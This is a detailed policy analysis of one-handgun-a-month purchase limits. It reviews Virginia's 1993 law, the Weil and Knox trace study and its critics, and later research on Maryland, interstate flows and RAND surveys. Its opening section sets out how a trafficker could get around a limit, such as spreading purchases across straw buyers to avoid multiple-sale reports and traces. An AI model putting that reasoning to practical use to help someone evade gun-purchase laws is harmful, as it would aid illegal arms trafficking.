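Suppose that a trafficker has a customer who wants 24 handguns this month. Without a limit, one buyer can get them all in an afternoon. With a limit of one handgun in 30 days, the trafficker needs 24 buyers. If he has more time, he needs fewer:

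| Time available | Handguns per buyer | Buyers needed for 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 24 |
| 90 days | 3 | 8 |
| 180 days | 6 | 4 |
| 365 days | 13 | 2 |
| 691 days | 24 | 1 |

A limit therefore hinders fast buying much more than it raises the price of guns. A single buyer could still acquire 11 guns, the number in an average straw-purchase case, in 301 days. But waiting ties up the trafficker's money for longer, requires him to store the guns or make more trips, and gives police more time to notice him.

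If he can't wait, he has to pay other people to buy for him. Suppose a trafficker would have bought all 24 guns himself, and each of the 23 people he now needs charges $100. At the Virginia and New York prices that Knight quoted, 24 handguns would bring in $7,200 to $10,800 more than they cost. Paying the recruits would take $2,300 of that, roughly a fifth to a third, so the business would still be profitable. A trafficker who already used a straw buyer who charged by the gun might not have to pay any more under the limit.

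The larger problem for the trafficker is probably that any recruit could talk and become a witness against him. To use an invented figure, if each recruit has a 2 percent chance of exposing him, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 2 percent with one recruit and 37 percent with 23. Close friends or relatives may be more loyal than strangers, but the risk clearly rises with the number of recruits. The trafficker also has to find them, and people willing to commit a federal crime for $100 may not be reliable.

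A limit has a drawback for investigators. A person who buys 24 pistols from one dealer triggers a multiple-sale report, and his name comes up each time police trace one of the guns. If police recovered six of them, he would have trouble claiming that all six were stolen. If a trafficker instead uses 24 people to buy one pistol each, no dealer files a report, and each trace leads to a different person who can plausibly say the gun was stolen. The trafficker has more potential witnesses against him, but police have less reason to look for them.

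### Guns that a limit doesn't reach

Purchase limits do not stop people who want only one gun. Koper cites a survey of juveniles held in four states, in which a third said they had asked someone, most often a friend or relative, to buy them a gun from a shop. A sister who buys one pistol for her brother commits the same crime as a member of a straw-purchase ring, but she stays within any limit that allows at least one purchase.

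Private sales are a bigger gap. Wintemute, Braga and Kennedy (2010) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that private parties had sold about 85 percent of recovered crime guns at least once. That figure would include any pistol that a trafficker bought in bulk from a shop and resold on the street, and a limit might have kept him from getting it. But many other guns pass from owner to owner for years before a criminal buys one, and a limit on dealers' sales does nothing about those later sales.

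Thieves don't need someone with a clean record to buy guns for them. The two kinds of theft in ATF's later survey involved nearly 30,000 guns, if none were counted twice. Theft is also a much stronger predictor of crime than bulk buying. In California, according to *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns*, owners reported 0.8 percent of guns lost or stolen within a year of purchase, but those guns made up 6.9 percent of guns that police recovered within a year. They were over-represented more than eightfold, whereas guns from multiple sales in Maryland were not over-represented.

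A corrupt dealer can evade a limit by selling guns without recording the sales. Such dealers are rare but can sell many guns, an average of 57 per case in ATF's later survey and more than 350 in the earlier one.

Gun shops have no record of homemade guns unless state law regulates the parts. These guns appeared in only 4 percent of the later cases, but their share rose from 2.7 percent in 2017 to 5.6 percent in 2021. Among the cases where agents knew how the makers got their components, 82 percent involved commercial kits or parts. California's limit now counts some of these parts, but a law that counts only finished handguns doesn't limit how many kits a trafficker can buy.

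## Did Virginia's limit reduce the flow of its guns to other states?

Virginia's 1993 limit probably did reduce the flow of its guns to other states. Among guns that police recovered in the Northeast and ATF traced to dealers in the Southeast, Virginia's share was 35 percent for guns bought before the limit and 16 percent for guns bought after it. Other causes, such as the prosecution of one large Virginia gun shop, may explain part of that fall. The figures also don't show that criminals in New York ended up with fewer guns, because traffickers could have bought them in Georgia or Florida instead.

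Most of the evidence comes from one analysis by Douglas Weil and Rebecca Knox of the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, the gun-control group whose study the Crime Commission heard before voting to keep the law. *Evaluating the Impact of Virginia's One-Gun-a-Month Law* (Weil and Knox, 1995) used data on 17,082 traced guns. *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms*, published a year later in the Journal of the American Medical Association, presents the main results and covers 14,606 of those guns.

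### Virginia against its neighbours

Weil and Knox compared Virginia with the rest of the Southeast before and after the limit. A count of Virginia guns alone could have risen even if traffickers were buying fewer guns there, because ATF more than doubled its yearly traces between 1990 and 1994, to about 85,000. The comparison assumes that any general change in tracing would affect all the southeastern states alike.

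Weil and Knox obtained ATF's trace database, which held about 295,000 guns traced between September 1989 and March 1995. Only 55,856 of the records included both the purchase date and the trace request date. Of those guns, 17,082 came from dealers in Virginia, the Carolinas, Georgia, Florida, Alabama, Mississippi or Tennessee. If a gun had passed through several dealers, they assigned it to the state of the last one.

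They then sorted the guns by whether the dealer was in Virginia and whether the customer bought the gun before or after July 1993. If the limit worked, Virginia should have supplied a smaller share of the guns bought later. The table combines the counts in the article with the results for individual states in the 1995 report.

| Where police recovered the gun | Virginia's share, bought before the limit | Virginia's share, bought after | Odds ratio (95% range) |
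|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 27.0% (3,201 of 11,876) | 19.0% (519 of 2,730) | 0.64 (0.58–0.71) |
| Five northeastern states together | 34.8% (1,103 of 3,169) | 15.5% (142 of 919) | 0.34 (0.28–0.41) |
| New York | 38.2% | 15.3% | 0.29 (0.23–0.36) |
| New Jersey | 28.7% | 17.7% | 0.53 (0.35–0.80) |
| Massachusetts | 18.0% | 5.9% | 0.28 (0.08–0.94) |
| Connecticut | 34.1% | 33.3% | 0.96 (0.21–4.39) |

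The fifth northeastern state, Rhode Island, had only 14 guns in the data, none of them bought after the limit.

New York accounts for 2,991 of the 4,088 northeastern guns, so the regional result largely reflects New York. The figures for the smaller states are much less certain. The percentages for Massachusetts imply that about 51 of its guns were bought after the limit, three of them in Virginia. Only about nine of Connecticut's guns were bought after the limit, too few to show whether anything changed.

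Subtracting the northeastern guns from the national totals gives the figures for the rest of the country, including Virginia itself. There, Virginia's share fell only from 24.1 to 20.8 percent, an odds ratio of about 0.83. Traffickers had been taking Virginia's guns to the Northeast, so a law aimed at traffickers should have had its largest effect there. A general slump in Virginia gun sales would have lowered the state's share more evenly across the country.

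### Working out the odds

The odds are the number of Virginia guns divided by the number from the other seven states. When Virginia supplies 35 of every 100 southeastern guns, the odds are 35 ÷ 65, or 0.54. When it supplies 16 of every 100, they are 16 ÷ 84, or 0.19, which is 65 percent lower. The exact counts give an odds ratio of 0.34, which is the 66 percent reduction that Weil and Knox reported for the Northeast. They also reported reductions of 36 percent for the whole country and 71 percent for New York.

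The report's summary also gives a reduction of 57 percent for New Jersey. This seems to be an error, because an odds ratio of 0.53 is a reduction of 47 percent, and the percentages in the same row of the report's table give the same result. The Virginia State Crime Commission repeated the 57 percent figure.

Weil and Knox sometimes describe the fall in the odds as a fall in "likelihood", which overstates the change. The chance that a southeastern gun recovered in the Northeast came from Virginia fell by 56 percent, from 34.8 to 15.5 percent.

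The 35 percent is Virginia's share of the guns traced to the Southeast, so it leaves out guns from New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and everywhere else outside that region. The Roanoke Times' *Va. Handguns Staying Home* (1995) got this right. The Virginian-Pilot's *1-Handgun-a-Month Law Cut Gun Traffic, Study Says* (1996) made a more serious mistake, reporting that police had traced 35 percent of all the guns seized in northeastern states to Virginia. The Crime Commission made the same mistake.

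Virginia's share depends on which source states are counted. In ATF's 2023 figures for New York, Virginia supplied 19 percent of the guns from the five southeastern states on Interstate 95 but only 8 percent of all the guns whose source ATF identified.

### Did other states replace Virginia's guns?

A fall in Virginia's share can't tell us whether fewer guns reached the Northeast. Suppose that police there recovered 100 southeastern guns before the limit, 35 of them from Virginia. Virginia's share could fall to 16 percent in very different ways:

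| What happened | Virginia guns | Guns from other southeastern states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Virginia's guns fell and nobody replaced them | 12 | 65 | 77 |
| Other states replaced every lost gun | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Virginia's guns held steady while other states' grew | 35 | 184 | 219 |

Criminals in the Northeast got 23% fewer guns from the Southeast if nothing replaced the lost Virginia guns, and no fewer if guns from other states replaced them all.

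The Crime Commission said that the number of Virginia guns recovered in the Northeast had fallen by 54 percent, but that figure was the fall in Virginia's share, from 35 to 16 percent. The number would have fallen by the same proportion only if the total had stayed the same, with guns from other states replacing every missing Virginia gun. If none had been replaced, the number would have fallen by about 65 percent.

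The raw counts don't settle the question, partly because the dates are unclear. The 1995 report says the 14,606 guns were bought since January 1985, but the article's abstract says since September 1989, when the trace database begins. The earlier date seems more likely, because removing older purchases cut the sample only from 17,082 to 14,606, and a 1989 cut-off would probably have removed many more.

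With the 1985 start date, guns traced from the Northeast to the other seven states averaged about 20 per month of purchase before the limit and 37 afterwards, while Virginia's average fell from 11 to 7. The other states' increase may reflect changes in tracing rather than replacement of Virginia's guns, because ATF was tracing far more guns by the end of the period and its database had no traces from before September 1989. With the 1989 start date, the other states' average falls from 45 to 37.

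Weil expected traffickers to replace at least some of the Virginia guns with guns from elsewhere. He told reporters that traffickers were "having to go to their next best source of firearms", according to the Roanoke Times. That source should be somewhat worse for them, perhaps because it is farther away or charges more. The limit could therefore have raised traffickers' costs even if they replaced every gun, but nobody measured street prices before and after it took effect.

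In reviewing the study, the National Academies accepted that the origin of traced guns had changed after the law, but noted that guns from other states might have replaced Virginia's and that the study did not address whether criminals did less harm with guns. An earlier change in Chicago's gun supply illustrates both concerns. After the Brady Act required background checks in states that had none, traffickers largely stopped bringing guns to Chicago from Mississippi and nearby states. Illinois dealers then supplied a larger share of Chicago's crime handguns, and the share of homicides committed with guns did not fall.

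Crime rates after Virginia's limit took effect also reveal little about whether it reduced the flow of guns. NRA-ILA's *One Gun A Month* (2000) points out that homicide in Washington fell 11 percent from 1993 to 1994, less than in 12 states. One of those states was New York, where it fell 17 percent. A supporter of the limit could cite New York as a success, since guns from Virginia had been going there too. But violent crime was falling across the country, and a limit on new purchases could not remove the guns that criminals already had.

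### Are traced guns too unusual to study?

Paul Blackman, the NRA's researcher, told the Crime Commission in 1995 that nobody could learn anything about crime from ATF's traces, however sophisticated the analysis. Police traced only a small fraction of the guns used in crimes, he said, and most traced guns had not been used in violent crimes.

Blackman's later article, *The Uses And Limitations Of BATF Tracing Data*, reports that New York City police recovered 13,382 guns in the first nine months of 1992 and submitted 1,231 for tracing. ATF completed traces on 824, or 6 percent of the guns recovered. ATF could not explain how police had chosen a similar sample in 1990. The National Academies also warn that national trace data from 1990 to 1995 do not represent the guns that police recovered, because most large cities did not yet trace every gun.

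Blackman stressed in his testimony that homicide investigations had led to only two traces to Virginia during a period with about 1,000 gun murders in New York City. But police had traced so few guns of any kind that the number of traces is weak evidence of how many murderers used Virginia guns.

Most traces involved illegal possession, but this also matters less than he suggested. Virginia's limit was meant to keep guns out of the illegal market. If New York police find an unlicensed man with a pistol from a Virginia shop, the gun has already reached that market, whether or not he has shot anyone.

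An unrepresentative sample can still give a fair comparison between states. If police trace twice as many pistols as a representative sample would include, but Virginia and Georgia sell the same mix of guns, both states' counts rise by the same proportion and Virginia's share doesn't change. The bias would produce a false effect only if it affected Virginia's guns differently from its neighbours', and if that difference were larger for guns bought after July 1993. Weil and Knox thought this unlikely because investigators don't normally know a gun's source state or purchase date until ATF has traced it.

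The same reasoning applies to another of Blackman's points. He argued that police in states with their own gun records might ask ATF to trace only the guns they couldn't find in those records, which would exaggerate how many came from other states. That would distort an estimate of the southeastern share of New York's guns, but it would have little effect on a comparison of Virginia with Georgia.

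Missing dates were another possible source of bias, since four-fifths of the guns in the database lacked a purchase date or trace date. Weil and Knox found that Virginia supplied 24 percent of the southeastern guns with a known purchase date and 21 percent of those without one. The shares were fairly similar, but this doesn't show whether the records with missing dates had the same pattern before and after the limit.

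They also repeated the analysis with the guns bought before 1985, which they had left out because ATF no longer routinely traced guns made before that year. The results were essentially the same.

### The investigators and the gun shop

Blackman had a better argument about traces that began with ATF's own investigations. In those cases, agents often knew where the guns came from before they traced them. If agents were watching a Virginia dealer, many of the guns they seized would be traced to Virginia. He testified that after the state passed its limit, ATF "decided to switch" to dealers in other states, and that traces to Virginia fell as a result.

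This could explain why the fall was concentrated in the Northeast, since ATF's investigations had focused on guns going to New York. But the Crime Commission noted that Blackman provided no documents or statistics to support his testimony. An ATF spokesman did say in 1995 that the agency was no longer making the same kind of trafficking cases in Virginia. He believed the law had forced traffickers to change their methods, which would account for the drop in cases, but Blackman's explanation would fit it equally well.

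Blackman later gave a more specific example. ATF had traced 41 percent of a sample of New York City guns to Virginia, the figure that helped Wilder pass the limit, and one Virginia shop had supplied many of those guns. A newspaper report put the shop's share at 27 percent of the Virginia guns, while an ATF case report put it at "the vast majority". ATF was investigating the shop at the time, partly through undercover purchases that went to New York. The owners said they had called ATF about suspicious buyers and been told to go ahead with the sales, but ATF said the shop had not cooperated.

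How much this shop could have distorted Weil and Knox's result depends on which report was right. If it supplied 27 percent of the Virginia guns in their New York data from before the limit and none afterwards, leaving out its guns would lower Virginia's earlier share from 38 to 31 percent. The odds that a gun came from Virginia would still fall by about 60 percent, compared with 71 percent in the original analysis. The shop could explain the whole fall only if it had supplied about 70 percent of the Virginia guns in the New York data from before the limit.

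"The vast majority" could mean 70 percent or more. But the 41 percent figure came from a sample of guns seized in one city in 1991, while Weil and Knox's data covered the whole state and several years of traces. One shop probably accounted for a smaller share of the larger set.

Even if the trace data were perfect, the prosecution of the shop's owners could explain the fall. They had pleaded guilty by early September 1992, ten months before the limit took effect. If prosecutors had shut down one of the main suppliers to New York, Virginia's share would have dropped without any new law. Year-by-year figures would help separate the two causes, because a fall due to the prosecution should have begun in 1992, but the 1995 report puts all purchases before July 1993 into one group.

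### Less time for police to find the newer guns

The data end in March 1995, when the oldest guns bought under the limit had been in circulation for 21 months and some guns bought before it had been in circulation for years. The later group therefore contains only guns that police recovered quickly, while the earlier group also includes guns that took longer to recover.

This creates a bias only if Virginia's guns normally moved faster or slower than guns from Georgia and Florida, which had the same amount of time to turn up. Traffickers favoured Virginia before the limit, so its guns probably reached northeastern police faster than average. In that case, Virginia's share of quickly recovered guns before the limit would have been higher than 35 percent, and the study would understate how far that share fell.

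The period after the limit did not cover a whole number of years, so seasonal changes in trafficking might have affected the result. Weil and Knox tested for this by leaving out guns bought more than a year after the law took effect, and got similar results. That test doesn't deal with the difference in age. Comparing guns that police recovered within, say, a year of sale in both periods would address it directly.

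The problem is smaller for New York if one of the NRA's criticisms is correct. NRA-ILA says that in 1991 and 1992 the city's police submitted only guns less than two years old for tracing. If so, many of New York's earlier guns were also recovered soon after they were sold, and the two groups were more alike than the dates suggest.

### Other laws that changed

Virginia tightened several other gun laws at about the same time, as the annotated Code in the Crime Commission's report shows:

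- In 1992 it made buyers show proof of residence as well as photo identification.
- In 1993 it let the police keep records of multiple handgun sales for 12 months and turned illegal sales by dealers from a misdemeanour into a felony.
- In 1994 it restricted purchases by people with new driving licences and set a minimum sentence of five years for supplying more than one gun to people who could not lawfully buy them. It also made it a felony for someone barred from having a gun to recruit a straw buyer.

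Any of these could have discouraged traffickers. The 1994 licence rule was aimed at visitors like Owen Francis, and the longer prison term was a stronger deterrent to straw buyers than the misdemeanour penalty for exceeding the limit. Weil and Knox checked the other southeastern states for changes in gun laws but did not try to separate the limit's effect from that of Virginia's other new laws. Their result is best read as the combined effect of everything that changed in Virginia around July 1993.

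Blackman suggested that Virginia's background check, which the NRA had supported, might deserve the credit. The check began in November 1989. If the study's earlier group goes back to 1985, some of its guns were sold before then, so the check could explain a little of the difference. It cannot explain any change between 1990 and 1994, because it applied throughout those years.

From March 1994, the federal Brady Act required background checks and a waiting period for handgun buyers in states without their own checks. Virginia was exempt because it already had an instant check. Georgia's law had added nothing to the federal minimum, so buying there became harder. This should have made Virginia more attractive by comparison, yet its share was much lower than before.

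### Did the missing guns come from multiple sales?

The limit restricts only purchases of more than one handgun in a month, but Weil and Knox did not check whether the traced guns had been bought that way. Blackman raised this in his testimony. Someone with access to ATF's multiple-sale reports could have matched them to the traces.

Such a match would be a much better test of the limit. If the limit caused the fall, Virginia handguns from multiple sales should have almost disappeared from the Northeast, while those bought one at a time should have declined less or increased as traffickers spread out their purchases. If both kinds fell equally, tougher penalties or a change in ATF's investigations would be a more likely cause.

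The study also counted rifles and shotguns, which the limit did not cover. Weil and Knox reasoned that including them probably made the law look less effective than it was, because traffickers could buy as many long guns as before. That is right if the limit caused the fall in handguns. Analysing the long guns separately would have helped test whether it did, since a similar fall among them would suggest another cause.

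If the State Police were right that the law had not significantly changed the number of multiple purchases, the limit can hardly have caused a large fall in trafficking. But they issued few waivers, which makes their claim doubtful.

### Who did the study?

Weil and Knox worked for an organization that campaigned for gun control, and they ended their 1995 report by urging Congress to consider a national version of Virginia's law. Two private foundations helped pay for the work. Blackman also had an interest, as an NRA employee.

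Their employer is a reason to check the work closely, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are wrong. Recalculating the odds ratios from the published counts gives the same results, and the researchers got the data through a freedom-of-information request that the NRA could also have made. They also acknowledged that traffickers might have moved to other states and that bias in tracing could have affected the result.

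The report calls the evidence "persuasive" that a limit disrupts the illegal movement of guns between states. The data support a narrower claim, that fewer of the southeastern guns that police in the Northeast recovered came from Virginia. They don't show how a national limit would work, because traffickers could no longer buy in a neighbouring state without one.

Later research on other laws fits the basic finding. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* found that from 2010 to 2017, states with more gun laws supplied crime guns to fewer other states.

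### From first to eighth, and Georgia's rise

The Crime Commission also relied on ATF rankings, which showed Virginia falling from first to eighth among source states after the limit. The fall appears to support Weil and Knox's result, but it was faster than would be expected from a law that affected only new sales. Traced guns were about five years old on average, according to research that Blackman cites, so most of the guns recovered in 1994 and early 1995 had probably been sold before July 1993.

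The two rankings may have covered different places or kinds of traces, or ATF may have changed which cases it pursued, as Blackman claimed. The Commission didn't explain how ATF had compiled the rankings. It called the list a ranking of source states in one passage and of East Coast source states in another.

Virginia remained the largest source of guns recovered in Washington, D.C. In 1994, ATF traced 266 guns recovered there to Virginia dealers, or 29.6 percent, compared with 241 to dealers in Maryland. Most came from the Virginia counties next to the city. Some of these guns must have been sold before the limit took effect. The limit would also do less to stop local purchases, because someone who lives in a Virginia suburb can buy one pistol and sell it across the river, whereas a courier to New York needs several guns to make the trip worthwhile.

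Georgia's ranking rose as Virginia's fell. The Crime Commission named Georgia the leading southeastern source state and said multiple gun purchases there had reportedly increased since Virginia passed its limit. The Commission gave no numbers, but this is the most direct sign in the record from those years that gun purchases shifted to another state. Georgia was already an important source for New York in 1991, so its rise didn't begin with Virginia's law.

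Georgia was still the largest source of guns traced across state lines from 2010 to 2019, at about 3,500 a year, according to *Interstate Highway Connections and Traced Gun Transfers*. Virginia also remained a source. The Trace (2019) found that in ATF's data for 2018, six years after Virginia repealed its limit, the state was among those whose exported guns were most likely to have been recovered within a year of sale.

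### South Carolina's earlier decline

Supporters of Virginia's limit often cited South Carolina, which in the mid-1970s had restricted purchases to one handgun every 30 days. Weil and Knox said that South Carolina had been a primary source of New York City's crime guns before its law but not after it.

The Crime Commission's figures for this decline are inconsistent. Its report first says that South Carolina supplied 39 percent of the guns traced from New York City before the law. In the next paragraph, it says that the state's share of handguns found at the city's crime scenes was 20 percent in 1973, had "more recently" grown to 39 percent, and was 3 percent by 1992. The report gives no year for the 39 percent.

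If South Carolina's share reached 39 percent shortly before the law took effect in 1976, the figures are consistent with the limit having worked. If it reached that level later, the share nearly doubled under the limit before it fell. Either way, the 1992 figure comes about 16 years after the law took effect, and New York's gun supply could have changed for many reasons in that time.

Some critics of Virginia's bill predicted that a limit would lead criminals to steal more handguns. The Commission found that handgun thefts followed similar trends in Virginia and South Carolina between 1972 and 1991, although only South Carolina had a limit for most of that period. This suggests that South Carolina's limit did not cause a large increase in thefts.

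South Carolina's experience is also consistent with displacement. By 1991, few of New York City's traced guns came from South Carolina, while 41 percent of those in ATF's sample came from Virginia, which then had no limit. Traffickers may have moved from South Carolina to Virginia after South Carolina's law and from Virginia to Georgia after Virginia's, but the surviving figures are too rough to establish either move.

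## What do studies of other states and later years find?

Later research has not settled whether purchase limits reduce trafficking. An evaluation of Maryland's 1996 law found modest improvements, a comparison of 54 cities found no effect on trafficking within states, and Knight's study of gun flows between states produced contradictory estimates. Researchers don't seem to have isolated the effect of Virginia's 2012 repeal of its limit or the limit's 2020 reinstatement, and there is very little evidence on whether limits reduce homicide.

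### Maryland after 1996

Maryland's limit took effect in October 1996 as part of the Maryland Gun Violence Act. Allegra Kim and Daniel Webster, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, compared Maryland and Baltimore with other places before and after the act. They used ATF traces to look for signs of trafficking, and death records to measure the share of homicides that involved handguns.

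*Evaluation of the 1996 Maryland Gun Violence Act* (Kim and Webster 2002) reported preliminary "modest declines" in some signs of trafficking and in the use of handguns in homicides. Kim and Webster (2003) reported that a smaller share of the handguns that police recovered from underage people appeared to have been trafficked. They concluded that the one-a-month limit seemed to have restricted the illegal supply of handguns to young people.

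Both reports are conference abstracts that give no figures, so readers can't tell how large the changes were or whether chance could explain them. Kim and Webster also tested the whole act, which included provisions besides the limit. The share of guns that were trafficked could fall because young people acquired more old or stolen guns, even if traffickers sold them as many as before.

Maryland's 2013 law requiring most handgun buyers to get a licence first may have done much more than its purchase limit. In slides for a media briefing in Oregon, Webster (2022) reported that guns reaching criminals within a year of their sale in Maryland fell by 76 percent after the licensing law. Among people on parole or probation in Baltimore, 40 percent said that the law had made it harder to get a gun. The purchase limit had already been in force for 17 years, so any trafficking that the licensing law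 stopped had continued despite the limit. Unlike a purchase limit, licensing can also deter a woman from buying a single pistol for her boyfriend.

### Fifty-four cities

*Effects of Policies to Promote Firearm Dealer and Owner Accountability* (Vernick and Bulzacchelli, 2007) presented a study of guns that police recovered between 2000 and 2002 in 54 cities with comprehensive tracing. The researchers, who included Webster, treated a short time to crime as a sign of trafficking. They also surveyed law enforcement agencies about what they did to make dealers obey the law.

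Gun trafficking within a state was lower where the state regulated dealers thoroughly and the authorities monitored them. It was also lower where the state regulated private handgun sales. One-a-month laws made no detectable difference.

This is evidence against using a limit to keep guns from a state's own criminals, but it has little bearing on whether a limit reduces exports to other states.

The study also compared places at one point in time. Only California, Maryland, South Carolina and Virginia had one-a-month laws in those years. South Carolina and Virginia had passed theirs because they were notorious for supplying traffickers. A state that starts with more trafficking than average could reduce it and still look no better than the others.

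The same study also shows how such comparisons can mislead. Laws that let police decide who may have a purchase permit seemed to reduce trafficking until the researchers accounted for how many people owned guns. Data from a single point in time can't show whether the permits reduced trafficking by reducing ownership or whether only places with few gun owners pass such laws.

### Each pair of states

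Earlier studies of interstate trafficking mostly counted how many guns a place imported or exported. Webster, Vernick and Hepburn, in *Relationship between licensing, registration, and other gun sales laws*, used traces from 25 cities and found that cities in states with licensing and registration got more of their crime guns from other states. Knight pointed out that this doesn't show whether the imported guns came from states with weak laws, so he examined the flow between each pair of states.

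Knight used ATF's traces for 2009. Police submitted about 240,000 guns that year, and ATF identified the source state of 145,000 of them. He left out Alaska and Hawaii and included the District of Columbia, which gave him 49 places and 2,401 possible flows, including sales within each place.

For each pair, he divided the number of guns from the source state by the number from the destination's own dealers, then took the natural logarithm. He used ten anti-trafficking laws to measure how strict each state was. Leaving out his adjustments for population and land area, his main estimate was:

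log(imported guns ÷ home guns) = −4.29 − 0.130 × (source's laws − destination's laws) − 0.546 × (distance in thousands of kilometres)

The negative numbers mean that imports fall as the source state becomes stricter or farther away. One more law in the source state is associated with about 12 percent fewer imported guns per home gun, and another 1,000 kilometres with about 42 percent fewer. One more law in the destination state has the same effect on this ratio as moving the source state about 230 kilometres closer.

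Knight's employer, Brown University (2011), illustrated the study with guns that went from Indiana to Illinois. Illinois had eight of the ten laws and Indiana had three. By Knight's formula, this five-law gap made Indiana about 1.9 times as large a supplier, relative to Illinois's own dealers, as it would have been with equally strict laws.

### What Knight found about purchase limits

Knight's ten laws did not include purchase limits, but he repeated the analysis with a list of 11 laws from the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group. The campaign gave 10 of the 29 available points to a one-a-month limit without exceptions, more than to any other law, and 3 points to a limit with two or more exceptions.

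The table shows Knight's estimates as percentages, with ranges calculated from his standard errors. Each row describes a source state with the law and a destination state without it.

| Law in the source state | Change in imported guns for each home gun | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One handgun a month, no exceptions | 34% fewer | 71% fewer to 53% more |
| One handgun a month, two or more exceptions | 44% more | 8% to 92% more |
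| Owners must report lost or stolen guns | 54% fewer | 69% to 31% fewer |

The estimate for strict limits is in the direction supporters would expect, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a large benefit from none. The estimate for limits with exceptions is in the opposite direction, and chance alone would not easily explain it.

States may adopt limits because traffickers already buy guns there. This is more likely than a limit with exceptions attracting traffickers, since they could buy even more freely in a state with no limit. Virginia still had the gun shops and the highway to New York in 2009. Knight had data for only one year, so he couldn't compare a state's exports before and after it passed a limit.

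Virginia, Maryland and California had limits in force in 2009, and New Jersey passed its law that year. With so few states, one unusual state could also have produced either result. Knight also estimated the effects of 11 laws at once, which makes an odd result for one of them less surprising.

### Where would the guns come from instead?

Knight's model also implies that when one state tightens its laws, some traffickers will buy in other states. The number of guns the law keeps off the street depends on how many traffickers give up and where the others go.

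In the simplest version of the model, traffickers who stop buying guns in Virginia switch to other sources in proportion to what those sources already supply. Knight thought this was unrealistic because a trafficker who used to drive to Virginia would probably prefer another state in the same region. So he tried a version in which states in the same region are closer substitutes for each other.

Suppose that New York loses 100 Virginia guns and traffickers replace them all. The table uses the 2023 trace figures for New York to compare two extreme cases:

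| Replacement guns come from | Spread across all sources | Only from other southeastern states on Interstate 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 13 | 35 |
| The Carolinas and Florida | 25 | 65 |
| New York's own dealers | 21 | 0 |
| Everywhere else | 41 | 0 |

Knight estimated traffickers' preference for staying in the same region at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 matches the first column and 1 means they switch almost entirely within the region. The true figure may be lower, because his method tends to exaggerate this preference. Even so, the model supports the idea that a limit in Virginia would send a good deal of business to Georgia and the Carolinas.

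Knight's main analysis can't be used to estimate how many of the 100 guns traffickers would replace, because it takes the number of guns reaching each state as given and explains only where they come from. To estimate changes in the total, Knight had to add assumptions about buyers. A stricter law in Virginia raises the price of guns in New York, but it reduces the number of guns there only if higher prices deter some criminals from buying.

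Knight had no data on street prices or on how many criminals had guns, so he used the share of robberies committed with a gun as a stand-in for gun possession among criminals. He then calculated what would happen if every other state copied a strict state's laws, so that traffickers gained nothing by buying guns elsewhere. In one version, the share of robbers with guns would fall from 31 to 27 percent in New Jersey and from 39 to 37 percent in New York. It would fall from 24 to 17 percent in the District of Columbia, partly because the District is small and close to states with weaker laws.

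He also calculated how much protection strict states lose because of their neighbours' weaker laws. New Jersey had all ten laws, but if every other state had been equally strict, it could have kept criminals' supply of guns the same with about eight. New York would have needed about nine. These figures describe ten laws together, none of them a purchase limit, so they can't show what a national one-handgun-a-month law would achieve. They do suggest that a state acting alone loses only a modest part of the benefit of its laws.

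### Virginia's repeal and return

Virginia ended its limit in July 2012 and brought it back in July 2020. If the limit reduces exports, Virginia's share of newly sold guns recovered in New York and Maryland should have risen after the 2012 change and fallen after the 2020 change. But no published study appears to have isolated the effect of either change.

Overall trace counts are weak evidence that Virginia's limit reduced its supply of guns to New York. In data from the 2010s, 451 guns traced in New York came from Virginia and 391 from Georgia. In 2023, with the limit back in force, Georgia supplied about 50% more than Virginia. However, the earlier data cover periods before and after the repeal, and Georgia could have overtaken Virginia because more traffickers went there for other reasons.

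The age of the guns is a bigger problem, because nearly two-thirds of the New York guns that ATF could date in 2023 were at least three years old. Only about a third could have been sold under the restored limit. If Virginia's guns were typical and the limit had halved the flow of new ones, Virginia's total would have fallen by only about 18 percent. A change in the number of traces or in New York's gun market could easily hide a drop that small. The delay between sale and recovery would also have made the effect of the 2012 repeal hard to see in the figures for 2013 or 2014.

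Both changes were also smaller than the one in 1993, because permit holders were already exempt by 2012 and are exempt under the 2020 law. A study that treats 2012 as a switch from a full limit to none would probably underestimate the effect of a limit without that exemption.

The year 2020 is especially hard to interpret because dealers' gun sales surged by about 65 percent across the country. Police could therefore have recovered more recently sold Virginia guns even if the limit was working. Comparing Virginia with its neighbours would help only if the surge affected them all similarly. Virginia's other new gun laws that spring complicate the comparison further.

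A better test would track handguns by the month dealers sold them. Researchers could count how many of the handguns sold in Virginia each month turned up in another state within a year, and do the same for Georgia and the Carolinas. They could then check whether any change was largest among guns from multiple sales. ATF has the necessary records, but it does not publish its raw trace data, only yearly totals for each state.

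Webster's slides report that after Missouri repealed its handgun licensing law, crime guns recovered within a year of sale doubled, and a larger share of the state's crime guns came from its own dealers. The slides cite Webster, Alcorn and colleagues (2013), *Preventing the diversion of guns to criminals through effective firearm sales laws*, for these findings. Missouri's law required every handgun buyer to get a permit, so its repeal affected far more sales than Virginia's did.

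### Do limits reduce violence?

Giffords goes well beyond the evidence on violence when it describes limits on bulk purchases as "proven to reduce gun trafficking and consequently gun violence". The most direct support for an effect on violence is Kim and Webster's preliminary finding about the use of handguns in Maryland homicides, but no figure for it has been published, and it concerns an act with several provisions.

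RAND, a research organisation that spent a decade reviewing studies of gun policy, doesn't appear to rate the evidence on purchase limits. Its *Gun Policy Expert-Opinion Tool* describes 19 policies, and purchase limits are one of the two that aren't linked to a review of the research. RAND (2026) announced the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review in January, covering 18 types of policy and 207 studies, up from 67 studies in the first edition. RAND is now more confident than before that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides.

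RAND has instead asked people what they think limits would do. *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts, Second Edition* combines RAND's 2016 and 2020 surveys of 173 researchers, advocates and others who work on gun policy. Of these, 147 favoured restrictive policies and 26 favoured permissive ones.

The typical member of the restrictive group expected a purchase limit to reduce gun homicides by five percentage points more than the typical member of the permissive group did. The difference was ten points for universal background checks. The two groups disagreed much more about whether a limit was a good policy, and their typical ratings fell on opposite sides of neutral.

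These answers are opinions about a stronger policy than any state could adopt alone. RAND described a limit that counted private sales as well as dealers' sales. It also told respondents whose answers depended on what other states did to assume that every state passed the law together. That assumption removes the main way of evading a state limit, which is to buy in another state.

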